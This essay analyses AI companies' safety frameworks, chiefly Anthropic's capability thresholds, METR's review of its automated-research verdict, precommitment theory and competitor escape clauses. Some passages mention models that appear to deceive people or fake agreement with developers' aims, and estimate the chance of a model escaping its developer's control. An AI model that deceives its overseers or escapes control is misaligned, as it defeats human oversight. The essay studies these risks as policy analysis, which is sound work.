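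In the second trial, experts had to write out a complete laboratory procedure for reconstructing a difficult virus. Graders counted critical failures, meaning mistakes serious enough to ruin the procedure, out of a possible 18. Anthropic had run the same trial on two earlier models:

| Model | Days allowed | Average score | Critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 8.4 |
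| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.61 | 5.6 |

Opus 4.6 is the newest of the three models and came second. But the models in the table rank in the same order as the number of days participants had with each, and Anthropic acknowledges that this may explain some of the differences. The trial therefore can't show whether Opus 4.6 is more or less helpful than its predecessor.

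Anthropic also lowered the cutoff for this trial. In earlier rounds, it had treated an average below 4.5 critical failures as an important warning sign. For Opus 4.6, it changed the figure to 1.8 after consulting experts about which mistakes would matter in a real laboratory. The average was 6.6, above both figures, so the change did not affect the verdict. But a model now has to do considerably better before Anthropic treats the result as a warning sign, and Anthropic made this change as its models were improving.

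All three trials ended with a written document, and even a good written plan is some way from a working weapon. Experts disagree about how much of a barrier hands-on skill is. Anthropic supported an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people do real laboratory work, to learn more. It called the results ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The most realistic evidence is therefore always about an older model, and a reassuring result wouldn't show that the new one is below the threshold.

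Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the next biological threshold, but called this conclusion "less clear" than it would have liked and expected later models to be harder to judge.

### "Cannot rule out" and "has been shown"

A developer that is unsure whether a model has the ability a threshold describes needs a rule for acting on a probability like 10 or 33 percent. It could add safeguards unless it can rule the ability out, or add them only once someone has shown that the model has it.

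In the example of 1,000 models, suppose that danger is "ruled out" when its probability is below 5 percent and "shown" when it is above 50 percent. With the good test, the first rule requires safeguards on all 270 models that pass. Two-thirds of those models don't need them, while 10 dangerous models fail the test and get none. The second rule doesn't require safeguards on any model, because even a pass raises the probability of danger to only 33 percent, so all 100 dangerous models are released without them. With the saturated test, the first rule requires safeguards on all 1,000 models and the second still requires them on none.

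Anthropic followed the first rule when it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed those protections. Google's Tracked Capability Level on human control includes a version of this rule.

A developer can require safeguards unless tests rule out a dangerous capability, or only once tests find one. The first rule is clearly safer when the danger is severe. It also gives the developer a reason to improve its tests, since only a good test can free a harmless model from unnecessary safeguards. Under the second rule, the developer benefits from bad tests because they fail to detect the capabilities that would require safeguards.

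One drawback of the first rule is that its verdict gives little information about how dangerous a model is. When Anthropic announces new safeguards, a government can't tell whether the company has found a danger or has only run out of useful tests. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rival companies to act, but it concedes that its uncertainty made for "a weak external case".

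The other drawback is that unnecessary safeguards are acceptable only while they are a fairly light burden. Anthropic found ASL-3 manageable. If the next set required security that could stop a powerful state, a company would be much less willing to adopt it on a 10 percent chance that the model had crossed the threshold, and more tempted to demand proof or redraw the threshold.

### Automated research and Claude Opus 4.6

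The second difficult verdict concerned automated AI research. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the company's threshold for this risk was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic had built a series of research tasks to rule out this ability, but Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of them. On one set of small research projects it scored 0.612, just over the 0.6 limit for ruling the ability out.

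Most of Anthropic's automated tests were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey. It asked sixteen of its technical staff whether three months of work on the model's tools would probably turn it into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". According to Anthropic, they had either judged a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model's abilities after thinking further. The company reported that none of the sixteen believed the model met the threshold.

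The staff had doubts because they found that Opus 4.6 couldn't manage an ambiguous week-long project by itself, missed simple solutions, and struggled to revise a plan when it learned something new. But they also thought it made them much more productive, with a median estimate of a 100 percent increase in output.

Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, but wrote that it was in "a gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult" and that models in the near future could well cross. It still did most of what a crossing would have required. The policy called for ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic wrote a report on that risk. This precaution was easy to take because it didn't require the company to hold back a product.

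In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with releasing the model under ASL-3 but thought the process was breaking down and was not on track to get the right answer reliably for Opus 5.

Later that month, Anthropic replaced the threshold, which had referred to one entry-level researcher, with one that refers to its entire research and engineering staff or to a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. In its first Risk Report under the new policy, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 was "still far" from being able to automate all of its AI research, and called the risk of a catastrophe from automated research very low. The same model had been in a gray zone under the old wording. Anthropic had reasons to want a threshold closer to the danger it feared, but the change also meant it no longer had to show that its models were below the old threshold, which it expected to be unable to do soon.

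### METR's review

Anthropic asked METR to review this part of the Risk Report. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the group agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but found the evidence inadequate to establish it. Most of its objections concern the survey:

- The most skeptical answer available was that replacement within three months was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. If all sixteen people had put the chance at 49 percent, Anthropic would have recorded sixteen reassuring answers.
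- Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied danger. METR had no reason to think that it pressed them hard in this case, but a check of this kind can only correct mistakes in one direction.
- The survey's title and opening lines told staff that Anthropic would use it to rule the next safety level in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR thought this could nudge people toward lower estimates.
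- In METR's earlier experiments, software developers had judged the effect of AI on their own work poorly.

The original version of the review, which METR (2026) recommends to readers, includes two more complaints. The more serious is that Anthropic counted one of the five people it contacted as a no, although that person never directly answered the question.

METR's more basic objection was that ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger. If AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analyzed the results, while people only chose the direction of the research, progress could still speed up enormously. Anthropic had only thin evidence on speed. It tracked how quickly its models were improving and thought the pace had been fairly steady for about a year, but had "low confidence" in this.

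METR agreed with the verdict because of evidence from outside the Risk Report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use only becomes available after release, so it could not have helped Anthropic decide whether to release the model. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it allowed publication and removed nothing.

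### What "double the rate of progress" means

Anthropic then had to explain what it meant by dramatic acceleration. The February policy described AI compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic said this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers. It chose the first meaning in version 3.1, in April 2026.

Finding better methods twice as fast would not double the overall pace of progress, as the policy's own figures show. In the earlier example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain, threefold from computation and threefold from better methods, and a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain. If AI helped researchers find two years' worth of better methods in one year while the supply of chips grew as before, methods would improve ninefold and computation threefold. The combined 27-fold gain equals a year and a half of normal progress.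 To reach 81-fold with the same chips, researchers would need to find three years' worth of better methods in a year, for a 27-fold gain from methods and threefold from computation. They would probably need to be more than three times as productive to do this, because doubling research effort doesn't necessarily double the results.

The July change, in version 3.4, excluded cases in which progress stays steady only because of AI. This could happen if new ideas were getting harder to find and AI was compensating. Anthropic reasoned that the trend might then continue, whereas the threshold is supposed to mark the start of runaway acceleration.

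In the current version, Anthropic measures the doubling in the rate of progress against both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained progress it saw before AI contributed much. This makes the threshold clearer, but a developer can't check it by testing a single model. It has to estimate how fast the whole company is progressing and guess how fast it would have progressed without AI.

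### The verdicts of 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic employees Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that Claude produced more than 80 percent of the code the company merged (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

Progress had not sped up by nearly as much. In its Risk Report that August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to an article carried by Webull. It rated the risk from automated research as low and judged that its models did not meet the threshold, but it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests were saturating. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critique of the document, thezvi complained that Anthropic several times conceded a version of his objections and then left its conclusions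 unchanged.

Google DeepMind found even less acceleration. In October 2026 it reported no significant speedup in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. This is close to the case Anthropic excluded in July, in which AI does much of the work but the overall trend holds steady.

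METR's findings in November suggested the opposite. METR put its main finding in the title of a report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. That finding concerns what models can do and doesn't directly show how fast a company's research is moving. But METR also assessed Anthropic and concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

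Zinner reported that Anthropic most recently concluded it has met the threshold. The company told US securities regulators this in November 2026, three months after concluding the opposite. The policy allows Anthropic to count progress it only expects, since waiting for a year of data would defeat the purpose of an early warning. Counting expected progress now partly serves the purpose Anthropic once intended for the sixfold buffer, but it depends on the company's forecast of its own progress, which outsiders have little means of checking.

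## Why make the promise before the danger exists?

If a developer waits until it has a dangerous model to choose its precautions, it will have a finished product and be under pressure from impatient customers and close rivals. Choosing earlier reduces that pressure, but an early decision is useful only if it still affects what the company does later. A precommitment is a step that makes a later choice harder to get wrong or to reverse. Philosophers and economists had studied precommitment for decades before AI developers tried it.

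### Masts, bets and flood plains

The usual example of binding oneself in advance is Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens sing without steering toward them. The social theorist Jon Elster argued in *Ulysses Revisited* (2000) that people bind themselves to guard against passion, changes in their preferences, and time inconsistency, in which a plan that looks best today stops looking best when the time comes to carry it out. They do it by removing options, delaying them, attaching penalties to them, or avoiding knowledge of them. A developer that has trained a model can't easily remove the option of releasing it. A published framework mainly attaches a penalty to careless release, because everyone can see the company break its word.

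The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, showed how such a cost can change a decision. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to pay $16,000, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000 the house would cost him $22,000, so he would walk away. A seller who understands this has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. Any forfeit over $4,000 would have the same effect.

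Schelling also listed ways such a commitment can fail. The seller might persuade the third party to cancel the bet. Someone who stakes a reputation instead of money needs an audience that can see both the promise and the outcome. Any "out" weakens the commitment, and a person who wants to retreat will look for "a rationalized reinterpretation of the original commitment". AI developers mostly stake their reputations, so vague wording such as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" is a serious weakness.

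Schelling's buyer binds himself to influence someone else, whereas Ulysses does it to control himself. Elster once saw constitutions as a society's way of tying itself to the mast, but the historian Jens Arup Seip objected that in politics people only try to bind others. Elster (2000), in *Preface and Acknowledgments*, called Seip's claim too stark but closer to the truth than his own old view. The claim fits AI companies fairly well. Safety staff may want a framework to restrain executives, and executives may want it made law to restrain their rivals.

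A promise can also be useful when nobody is weak-willed. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, gave the example of a government that would prefer no houses on a flood plain. Once people have built there, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People can foresee this, so they build, and a government that makes the best decision at every step ends up paying for the dams. A law against building would have avoided the problem. Kydland and Prescott stressed that this happens even when officials consider the whole future at each decision, because by then the public has already acted on its expectations of what they will do.

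The same thing can happen inside an AI company. If engineers expect management to release the next model whether or not its filter for dangerous requests is ready, they have less reason to finish the filter on time. Waiting for it on release day will then be expensive, partly because everyone expected the company not to wait.

### How much must a broken promise cost?

Suppose a model has reached a threshold and the safeguard isn't ready. Delay would cost the developer 20, mostly in lost sales. A careless release would cost it 12, counting lawsuits, lost trust and its own share of any harm. So the developer releases the model. Now suppose the developer had promised to wait, and breaking the promise would cost it a further *k*. Releasing the model would then cost 12 + *k*, so the developer waits only if *k* is more than 8.

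A smaller *k* can still be useful if the promise comes early enough. Suppose the developer could have the safeguard ready on time by spending 15 in advance. Without a promise, it wouldn't spend 15 to avoid a loss of 12. A *k* of 4 raises the loss from a careless release to 16, so the developer builds the safeguard. Any *k* above 3 would have the same effect. With a *k* of 4, the developer still wouldn't delay a model to keep its promise, because delaying would mean a loss of 20.

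Now suppose the promised safeguard turns out to be worthless, perhaps because attackers can bypass it in a way the developer can't fix. Waiting means a loss of 20, and the developer still faces the loss of 12 afterward, for a total of 32. Breaking the promise means a loss of 12 + *k*. If *k* is above 20, the developer waits even though waiting brings no benefit.

| Cost of breaking the promise (*k*) | If the safeguard works | If the safeguard is worthless |
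|---|---|---|
| 0 | Releases at once | Releases at once |
| 10 | Waits | Releases at once and loses 10 |
| 25 | Waits | Waits and wastes 20 |

Whether the most rigid promise is worth making also depends on the harm to other people. If a careless release would do 28 in harm to outsiders, the total loss would be 40. Waiting for a safeguard that works means losing 20 to prevent that loss of 40, so the promise saves 20. If the safeguard is worthless, waiting wastes 20. The rigid promise therefore does more harm than good, on average, if the safeguard is more likely than not to be worthless. With *k* at 10, the loss from a worthless safeguard is only 10, and the promise is worth making unless the chance of that is above two in three.

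A moderate penalty looks like the best of the three, but it is hard to maintain. It works only if the public punishes a broken promise even when the developer has a good excuse. If people forgive good excuses and can't tell them from bad ones, the developer will always have an excuse, *k* will fall below 8, and the developer will release the model carelessly even when the safeguard would have worked.

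### Plans, goals and promises

Safety frameworks mix contingency plans, public goals and binding promises. They can look alike on the page, but they differ in *k*.

A contingency plan sets out what a company intends to do if something happens, so that nobody has to decide in a hurry. A company that thinks of a better plan should switch to it, and can do so without penalty. Google DeepMind's 2024 statement that it would pause "or implement additional protocols" was close to a plan. A company that sets a public goal names a target and reports whether it got there, and missing the target is embarrassing. A binding promise makes the consequences of breaking it so severe that the company does something it would otherwise choose not to do.

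The goals in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) belong in the middle category. Anthropic can change them, but says it will try to avoid making them less ambitious just because it failed to carry them out. Some are easy to meet. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic completed its goal of launching ambitious security research by choosing two projects and starting work on them, which doesn't yet make anything more secure. The jailbreak-finding goal it met in October was more demanding. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that goal as it stood in February, along with goals the company has substantially changed, so readers can compare the old and new versions.

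Much of the anger at Anthropic in 2026 came from confusion between these categories. Many readers took the commitment to pause in its 2023 policy, which it has since removed, for a binding promise, although the company could always revise the text. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite, accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He had seen the policy as a first version that the company would improve, and had never considered a voluntary pause one of its main purposes.

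### A deadline for the company's own staff

One purpose was to get employees to build safeguards sooner by making clear that a model can't launch without them. Anthropic calls this a forcing function. In his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky described how a company that expects a dangerous ability in a given number of years could work backward to figure out whom it needs to hire now. Anthropic had already reported that its security and safety teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3.

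When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it judged this part a success because the ASL-3 standard had pushed the company to develop increasingly accurate classifiers for chemical and biological weapons.

Karnofsky gave a more detailed and more mixed verdict at the same time. He believed Anthropic's models would have been easier to jailbreak for these purposes without something very similar to the policy. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy, but he gave more weight to how it helped coordinate work across the company. Engineers had to keep the classifiers cheap to run and fit them into the systems that serve customers. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get partner companies to apply the same rules. Most of these people had other priorities, and the policy made clear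 to all of them that the company wanted this done. Even so, he was unsure whether the result had been worth the effort.

He thought the effect on security was mixed. He considered it good that the policy led Anthropic to build up its security staff. The policy also drew attention to a few measures, above all limits on how fast data can leave the company's network, which make it harder to steal files as large as a model's weights. He called those limits a reasonable bet but worried that the company had neglected the many small, dull improvements that protect against all sorts of attacks. Employees also disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some thought it required stopping a skilled employee with authorized access from stealing the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others had an easier standard in mind, which he thought Anthropic probably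 met even without the new limits.

For the level after ASL-3, the forcing function stopped working. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and staff understood that the company would then have to protect its model weights from states. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in two years without pausing development or coming close to it. The sense of urgency disappeared, and the options seemed to be long shots or ordinary gradual improvement. He concluded that a forcing function works best with an ambitious but achievable target.

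These verdicts come from the company that wrote the policy and the man who led its revision, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without it. Anthropic takes other companies' similar classifiers for biological weapons as a sign that its example spread, but they could also mean that such classifiers would have appeared anyway. Critics have also questioned how well the defenses work, and one estimated that a fairly determined person could still jailbreak any model in about ten hours. Karnofsky's account of the coordination is the best evidence that the policy mattered, because it describes work that a company could easily have left half done.

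He argued that a forcing function never depended on an ironclad commitment, since managers will work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing their own published standard. In the arithmetic, this is the case where *k* is too small to cause a delay but large enough to make the company prepare.

### Rivals, evidence and regulators

Anthropic also hoped to start a "race to the top", in which other companies would adopt similar policies and then compete to have better safeguards. By GovAI's count, eleven companies followed Anthropic in adopting such policies.

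Evidence of companies competing to be stricter is harder to find. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades nine developers, found that even the leaders in safety were retreating from earlier commitments. Of the eight developers also graded the previous winter, four had a lower overall grade and only Meta had a higher one. For safety frameworks alone, Anthropic had the best grade, a B-, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The overall grades cover much more than frameworks, so they don't prove that the frameworks got worse, but if companies were competing to be stricter, more grades should have risen than fallen.

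Karnofsky used to expect that in such a race companies would compete over the wording of their policies, which would then improve their behavior. He now expects a few companies with committed employees to do something useful, such as publishing a serious risk assessment, and others to copy the visible parts.

The third aim was a shared understanding of the risks. Anthropic concluded that the zone of ambiguity had mostly prevented one from emerging. Karnofsky said he had been wrong to imagine a single line that companies would cross early enough to avoid serious risk but late enough that a campaign for global action could realistically succeed.

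He was happier with the policy's effect on public reporting. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report explaining why it believed its safeguards met the ASL-3 standard, and in gathering the information, it learned where its defenses were weakest. Since then, when someone proposes loosening a safeguard, colleagues often point out that the company will have to explain the change in its next update. Having to explain changes is a modest form of precommitment, since it makes a bad change more awkward but doesn't forbid it.

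The frameworks' designers also wanted a trial run for regulation. METR had expected the frameworks to reduce the risk of catastrophe significantly compared with business as usual, but not enough without regulation. In his 2024 primer, Karnofsky wrote that companies could try out if-then commitments and learn which ones were practical before a government made them compulsory. This aim has succeeded most visibly, with framework laws in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic said its policy had been intended to encourage such rules.

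But those laws mainly require a company to have a framework. Karnofsky didn't think any government had come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause under specified conditions. Anthropic blamed a political climate that now favored competitiveness and economic growth for this. Karnofsky also observed that lawmakers find it much easier to require what companies already do than what nobody has tried. If he is right, a company does little for regulation by promising security it can't achieve, and might do more by showing that a modest safeguard is affordable.

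### Lines drawn before money is at stake

The best argument for writing thresholds early is that people judge more fairly before they know what they stand to lose from the answer. In the traditional account described by Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, precommitment is a decision made calmly to prevent later ones driven by emotion. In 2023, no AI company's launch date depended on the exact definition of a dangerous biology model. An early threshold also gives outsiders a baseline, so if a company moves the threshold just as its models approach it, they can see the change and ask why.

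Karnofsky described enormous pressure inside Anthropic to conclude that its models lacked the next set of dangerous abilities. If they had those abilities, the old policy would have required a unilateral slowdown, which he thought would badly damage the company and do little for the public. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wished it weren't in that position.

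His account supports both sides. Someone who favors early lines will say that such lines exist to resist this pressure. Karnofsky drew the opposite lesson, that severe consequences distort the risk assessment, and GovAI likewise reported a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. The worked example left out this way of escaping a promise. A developer that faces a loss of 20 for waiting and 37 for breaking its word may lose least by arguing that its model never reached the threshold. A larger *k* makes that more tempting, and ambiguous tests make it easier.

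Some critics argue for retroactive if-then commitments, meaning that developers should act as though they had made their promises several years ago, even if they made none at the time. In 2020, someone listing conditions for a pause might well have included an AI that appeared to deceive people or to fake agreement with its developer's aims. Models have since done such things, or come close. These critics conclude that developers should stop until safety researchers at least agree on what precautions are necessary and developers have fully put them in place. In their view, it doesn't matter much if a case is borderline, because developers should pause once a model looks potentially dangerous.

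The argument is a useful test of how far standards have drifted. Behavior that would have alarmed many people in 2020 now appears in routine safety reports, and each small step made the next seem more normal. But hindsight makes it easy to choose the lines that models have since crossed. Someone in 2020 might also have demanded a pause when a computer could write a convincing student essay, and few people would now want to enforce that. A condition invented afterward also lacks the main advantage of a precommitment, which is that its author didn't know how things would turn out. The argument would be much stronger if it relied on conditions that a developer wrote down at the time.

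### Lines in the wrong place

Developers who set thresholds early know less about the danger, so they often set them in the wrong place. Anthropic required a sixfold safety buffer that depended on measurements nobody could make. The security it had in mind for later models may have been impossible for a single company. Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that the highest security level is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. It considered defining its later safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but decided this would defeat the spirit of the policy.

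Karnofsky had doubted from the start that a company could secure its models against states if powerful AI arrived very soon. He supported the goal anyway, because he thought it was good to agree on what was desirable, start working toward it and figure something out later. He hadn't expected people to treat Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a set of hard promises that would be very difficult to change. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and is among the policy's harshest critics, called the old version "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic should never have published it, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The same article argues that a company deserves blame for making a promise it was bound to break, even if breaking it is the right decision.

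A company that has set a threshold badly should be able to change it, but outsiders then have to work out whether the company changed it because it was wrong or because it was inconvenient. Companies don't always give their reasons. GovAI noted, for example, that Anthropic's February 2026 policy dropped radiological and nuclear risks without explaining why. Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that any loosening is bad. That is reasonable if outsiders can assess the merits, but when they can't, it makes sense to be suspicious of a change that is convenient for the company.

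In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, the economists Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) studied people who expect to learn more about their needs later but also to be tempted to spend too much. The new information makes freedom valuable, and the temptation makes restrictions valuable. They found that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of savings. Anthropic's current policy is similar in that it promises to keep at least its ASL-3 protections and leaves most stronger measures to later judgment. But unlike the saver in the model, who can't lower the minimum, Anthropic can rewrite its policy.

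Another option is to keep a strict rule and add an exit for emergencies. *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (1991) examined governments that fix their exchange rate but can change it under stress. In principle, a well-designed exit can leave a country better off, but governments find it hard to make one work because people don't fully trust them to use it properly. An AI developer with an exit in its framework has the same difficulty, and because the promise is voluntary, the developer also decides what counts as an emergency.

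## What happens to the promise when competitors do not share it?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all planned for the possibility of a careless rival. A developer that pauses to finish its safeguards makes only its own models safer. If a competitor carries on, the public may face much the same danger, and the careful developer has lost customers for little benefit. How likely a developer is to keep a promise to pause depends largely on what the competitor wants.

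### Two kinds of rival

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a model that needs better safeguards, and each can pause or continue. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for A and then for B, counting both profit and safety.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A continues | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies do best when both pause. If A expects B to pause, it should pause too, because 4 is better than 3. If A expects B to continue, it should continue, because 2 is better than 0. Suppose A thinks the probability that B will pause is *p*. Pausing is then worth 4*p* to A on average, and continuing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* + 2. A pauses only if *p* is above two-thirds. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side mainly needs to be sure that the other will pause.

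Most promises to pause are effective in this game. If A pauses first and B can see it, B's best response is to pause too, so even an unconditional promise is fairly safe as long as B believes it. A promise to pause if B does is safer still, because A never risks getting 0.

Now suppose B cares much less about safety and much more about catching up. A's numbers stay the same.

| | B pauses | B continues |
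|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 1 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

B continues whatever A does, and gains most when A pauses. A can work this out, so it continues too. An unconditional promise to pause would leave A with 0, and A would be under heavy pressure to break it. A could keep a promise to pause if B does, but only because B never pauses, so the promise would change nothing.

A can still keep promises that put it at little disadvantage whatever B does, such as filtering requests for help with biological weapons or publishing an assessment of its own risks. It can also promise to pause when it is so far ahead that B couldn't catch up during the pause. Otherwise, somebody has to change B's incentives. A fine of more than 3 for continuing would make B pause in every case. B would then end up with 1, compared with 2 in a race, so it would probably lobby against the fine.

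In a prisoner's dilemma, each side is tempted to cheat but both would be better off if neither did. B would have those incentives if it valued a joint pause at 3 instead of 1. It would still prefer to continue while A paused, but it would sign an enforceable agreement, because 3 is better than the 2 it gets from racing.

Karnofsky argued that the present situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. He thought that some companies not far behind the leaders, which he didn't name, would see a unilateral pause as an opportunity, not a warning. That alone doesn't rule out a prisoner's dilemma, since a rival in one would also welcome the opportunity. But Karnofsky also denied that the race to powerful AI is a coordination problem, which suggests he had something like the second table in mind. If he is right, offering these companies a deal would be pointless, but if he is wrong about even one important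 rival, a company that has given up on a deal might miss one that was possible. He allowed that the situation could change, and said he wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible.

The rival may also gain less than it seems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them so closely. They learn from American models and reuse methods that American companies have already shown to work, so if the leaders slow down, the followers have less to copy. The article concludes that restricting American developers' computing power or their use of AI for research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding finished models back for longer might even widen the lead.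 This argument applies less to an American rival that is only weeks behind and has its own methods.

### Clauses about competitors

METR anticipated this problem when it proposed these policies in 2023, and suggested that developers include an escape clause. A developer could keep building more powerful models if it believed that the risk from other developers was unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. It would also have to say clearly that the danger of catastrophe was immediate, and keep pressing for limits on every developer, including itself.

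The warning was meant to deter companies from using the exit, since few would want to tell a government that their product could cause a catastrophe just to avoid a delay. But a company whose test results are ambiguous can't honestly give that warning, because it knows only that it can't show the risk is low. Karnofsky later thought the clause was based on overestimates of how much tests would reveal and how willing policymakers would be to treat AI as dangerous until proven safe. He would now tone down the language about immediate risk.

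Anthropic put its own escape clause in a footnote, and GovAI traced how the clause broadened. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor's recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, it was enough that another developer, not necessarily a bad actor, had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, while investing significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

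OpenAI added a competitor clause in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce what it requires of itself. It must first:

- rigorously confirm that the other developer's release has changed the risks;
- judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- acknowledge the change in public;
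- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The clause is easier to use than METR's because OpenAI doesn't have to call its own model dangerous. The last condition keeps companies from lowering their safeguards to the level of the least protective company, but lets them come close. If one company had almost no safeguards, several others could weaken theirs a great deal and each still be more protective than that company.

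Google DeepMind raised the same concern in the February 2025 version of its framework. It wrote that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the field adopts them broadly, and that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. This condition applies to nearly everything that follows in the document, and because the wording is only "might depend", outsiders cannot tell when the condition has failed.

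Appendix A of Anthropic's February 2026 policy separates three scenarios:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay its work as needed to contain catastrophic risks, for as long as the lead lasts.
- If its relevant competitors have strong protections, it will hold itself to a similar standard.
- If neither is true, it doesn't promise to wait. It will make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost.

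The first two promises can survive competition, since a company with a long lead can pause without falling behind, and a company whose rivals are careful has less to lose from pausing. But Anthropic decides which scenario it is in. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post sharply critical of the company, reports that Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had given up much of "a several-month model lead" by holding back a model called Mythos. Several months could be a clear lead or a thin one, depending on how long the safeguards take.

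Karnofsky didn't expect much from these commitments in either direction. He saw them as a signal of intentions, and pointed out that it is hard to know what safeguards a competitor has or how capable its unreleased models are. If Anthropic promised to pause unless it had positive evidence of its rivals' safety, it might have to make a costly stop that nobody thought was a good idea.

### Marginal risk

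All these clauses rely on marginal risk, meaning the risk that one developer's model adds to the risk other developers' models already pose. Sometimes this is the right measure. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a certain poison, a second company does little good by refusing to explain it.

But every developer can use the argument at once. Suppose five companies have equally capable models, and a terrorist group needs only one of them. While all five models have safeguards, the chance of an attack is 1 percent a year. Once any model lacks safeguards, the chance rises to 5 percent and stays there however many companies follow. After one company drops its safeguards, each of the other four can correctly calculate that dropping its own would add no risk. Once all five have dropped them, each can report a marginal risk of zero, although together they have made an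 attack five times as likely. No company can then reduce the risk by restoring its safeguards alone.

The company that goes first can't honestly use the argument, because its own marginal risk is 4 percentage points. But companies often release similar models within weeks of each other and can't see much of each other's safeguards, so several could sincerely believe that another company had gone first.

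Marginal reasoning is a much weaker excuse when the danger comes from the model itself. Suppose each of the five models has an independent 2 percent chance of escaping its developer's control. The chance that at least one escapes is about 9.6 percent. If one company holds its model back, the figure falls to about 7.8 percent. That company's model therefore adds about 1.8 percentage points of risk, almost as much as the 2 points it would add if no other company had a dangerous model.

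If Anthropic goes ahead partly because of a marginal-risk argument, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of the board, must approve the Risk Report that explains the decision. If the company goes ahead with a high-risk system, the report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with competitors' and describe what Anthropic did to alert the public and encourage regulation. These disclosures preserve part of METR's warning. GovAI suggested going further by having the board approve the release of any model above a certain capability level, which would take little effort and wouldn't depend on which argument the company used.

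### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Before 24 February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". The company would have to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 removed that language. According to GovAI, it is now unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it couldn't meet the commitments it still makes unilaterally.

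Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards but changed its plan for stronger ones. Under the old policy, as GovAI explained, Anthropic started from a high standard and would lower it only if competitors didn't have similar safeguards. Under the new policy, it starts from a lower standard and will raise it only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Security at RAND's fourth level became a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic also stopped promising to write an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks of automated research to an acceptable level, although its Risk Reports may cover some of the same material.

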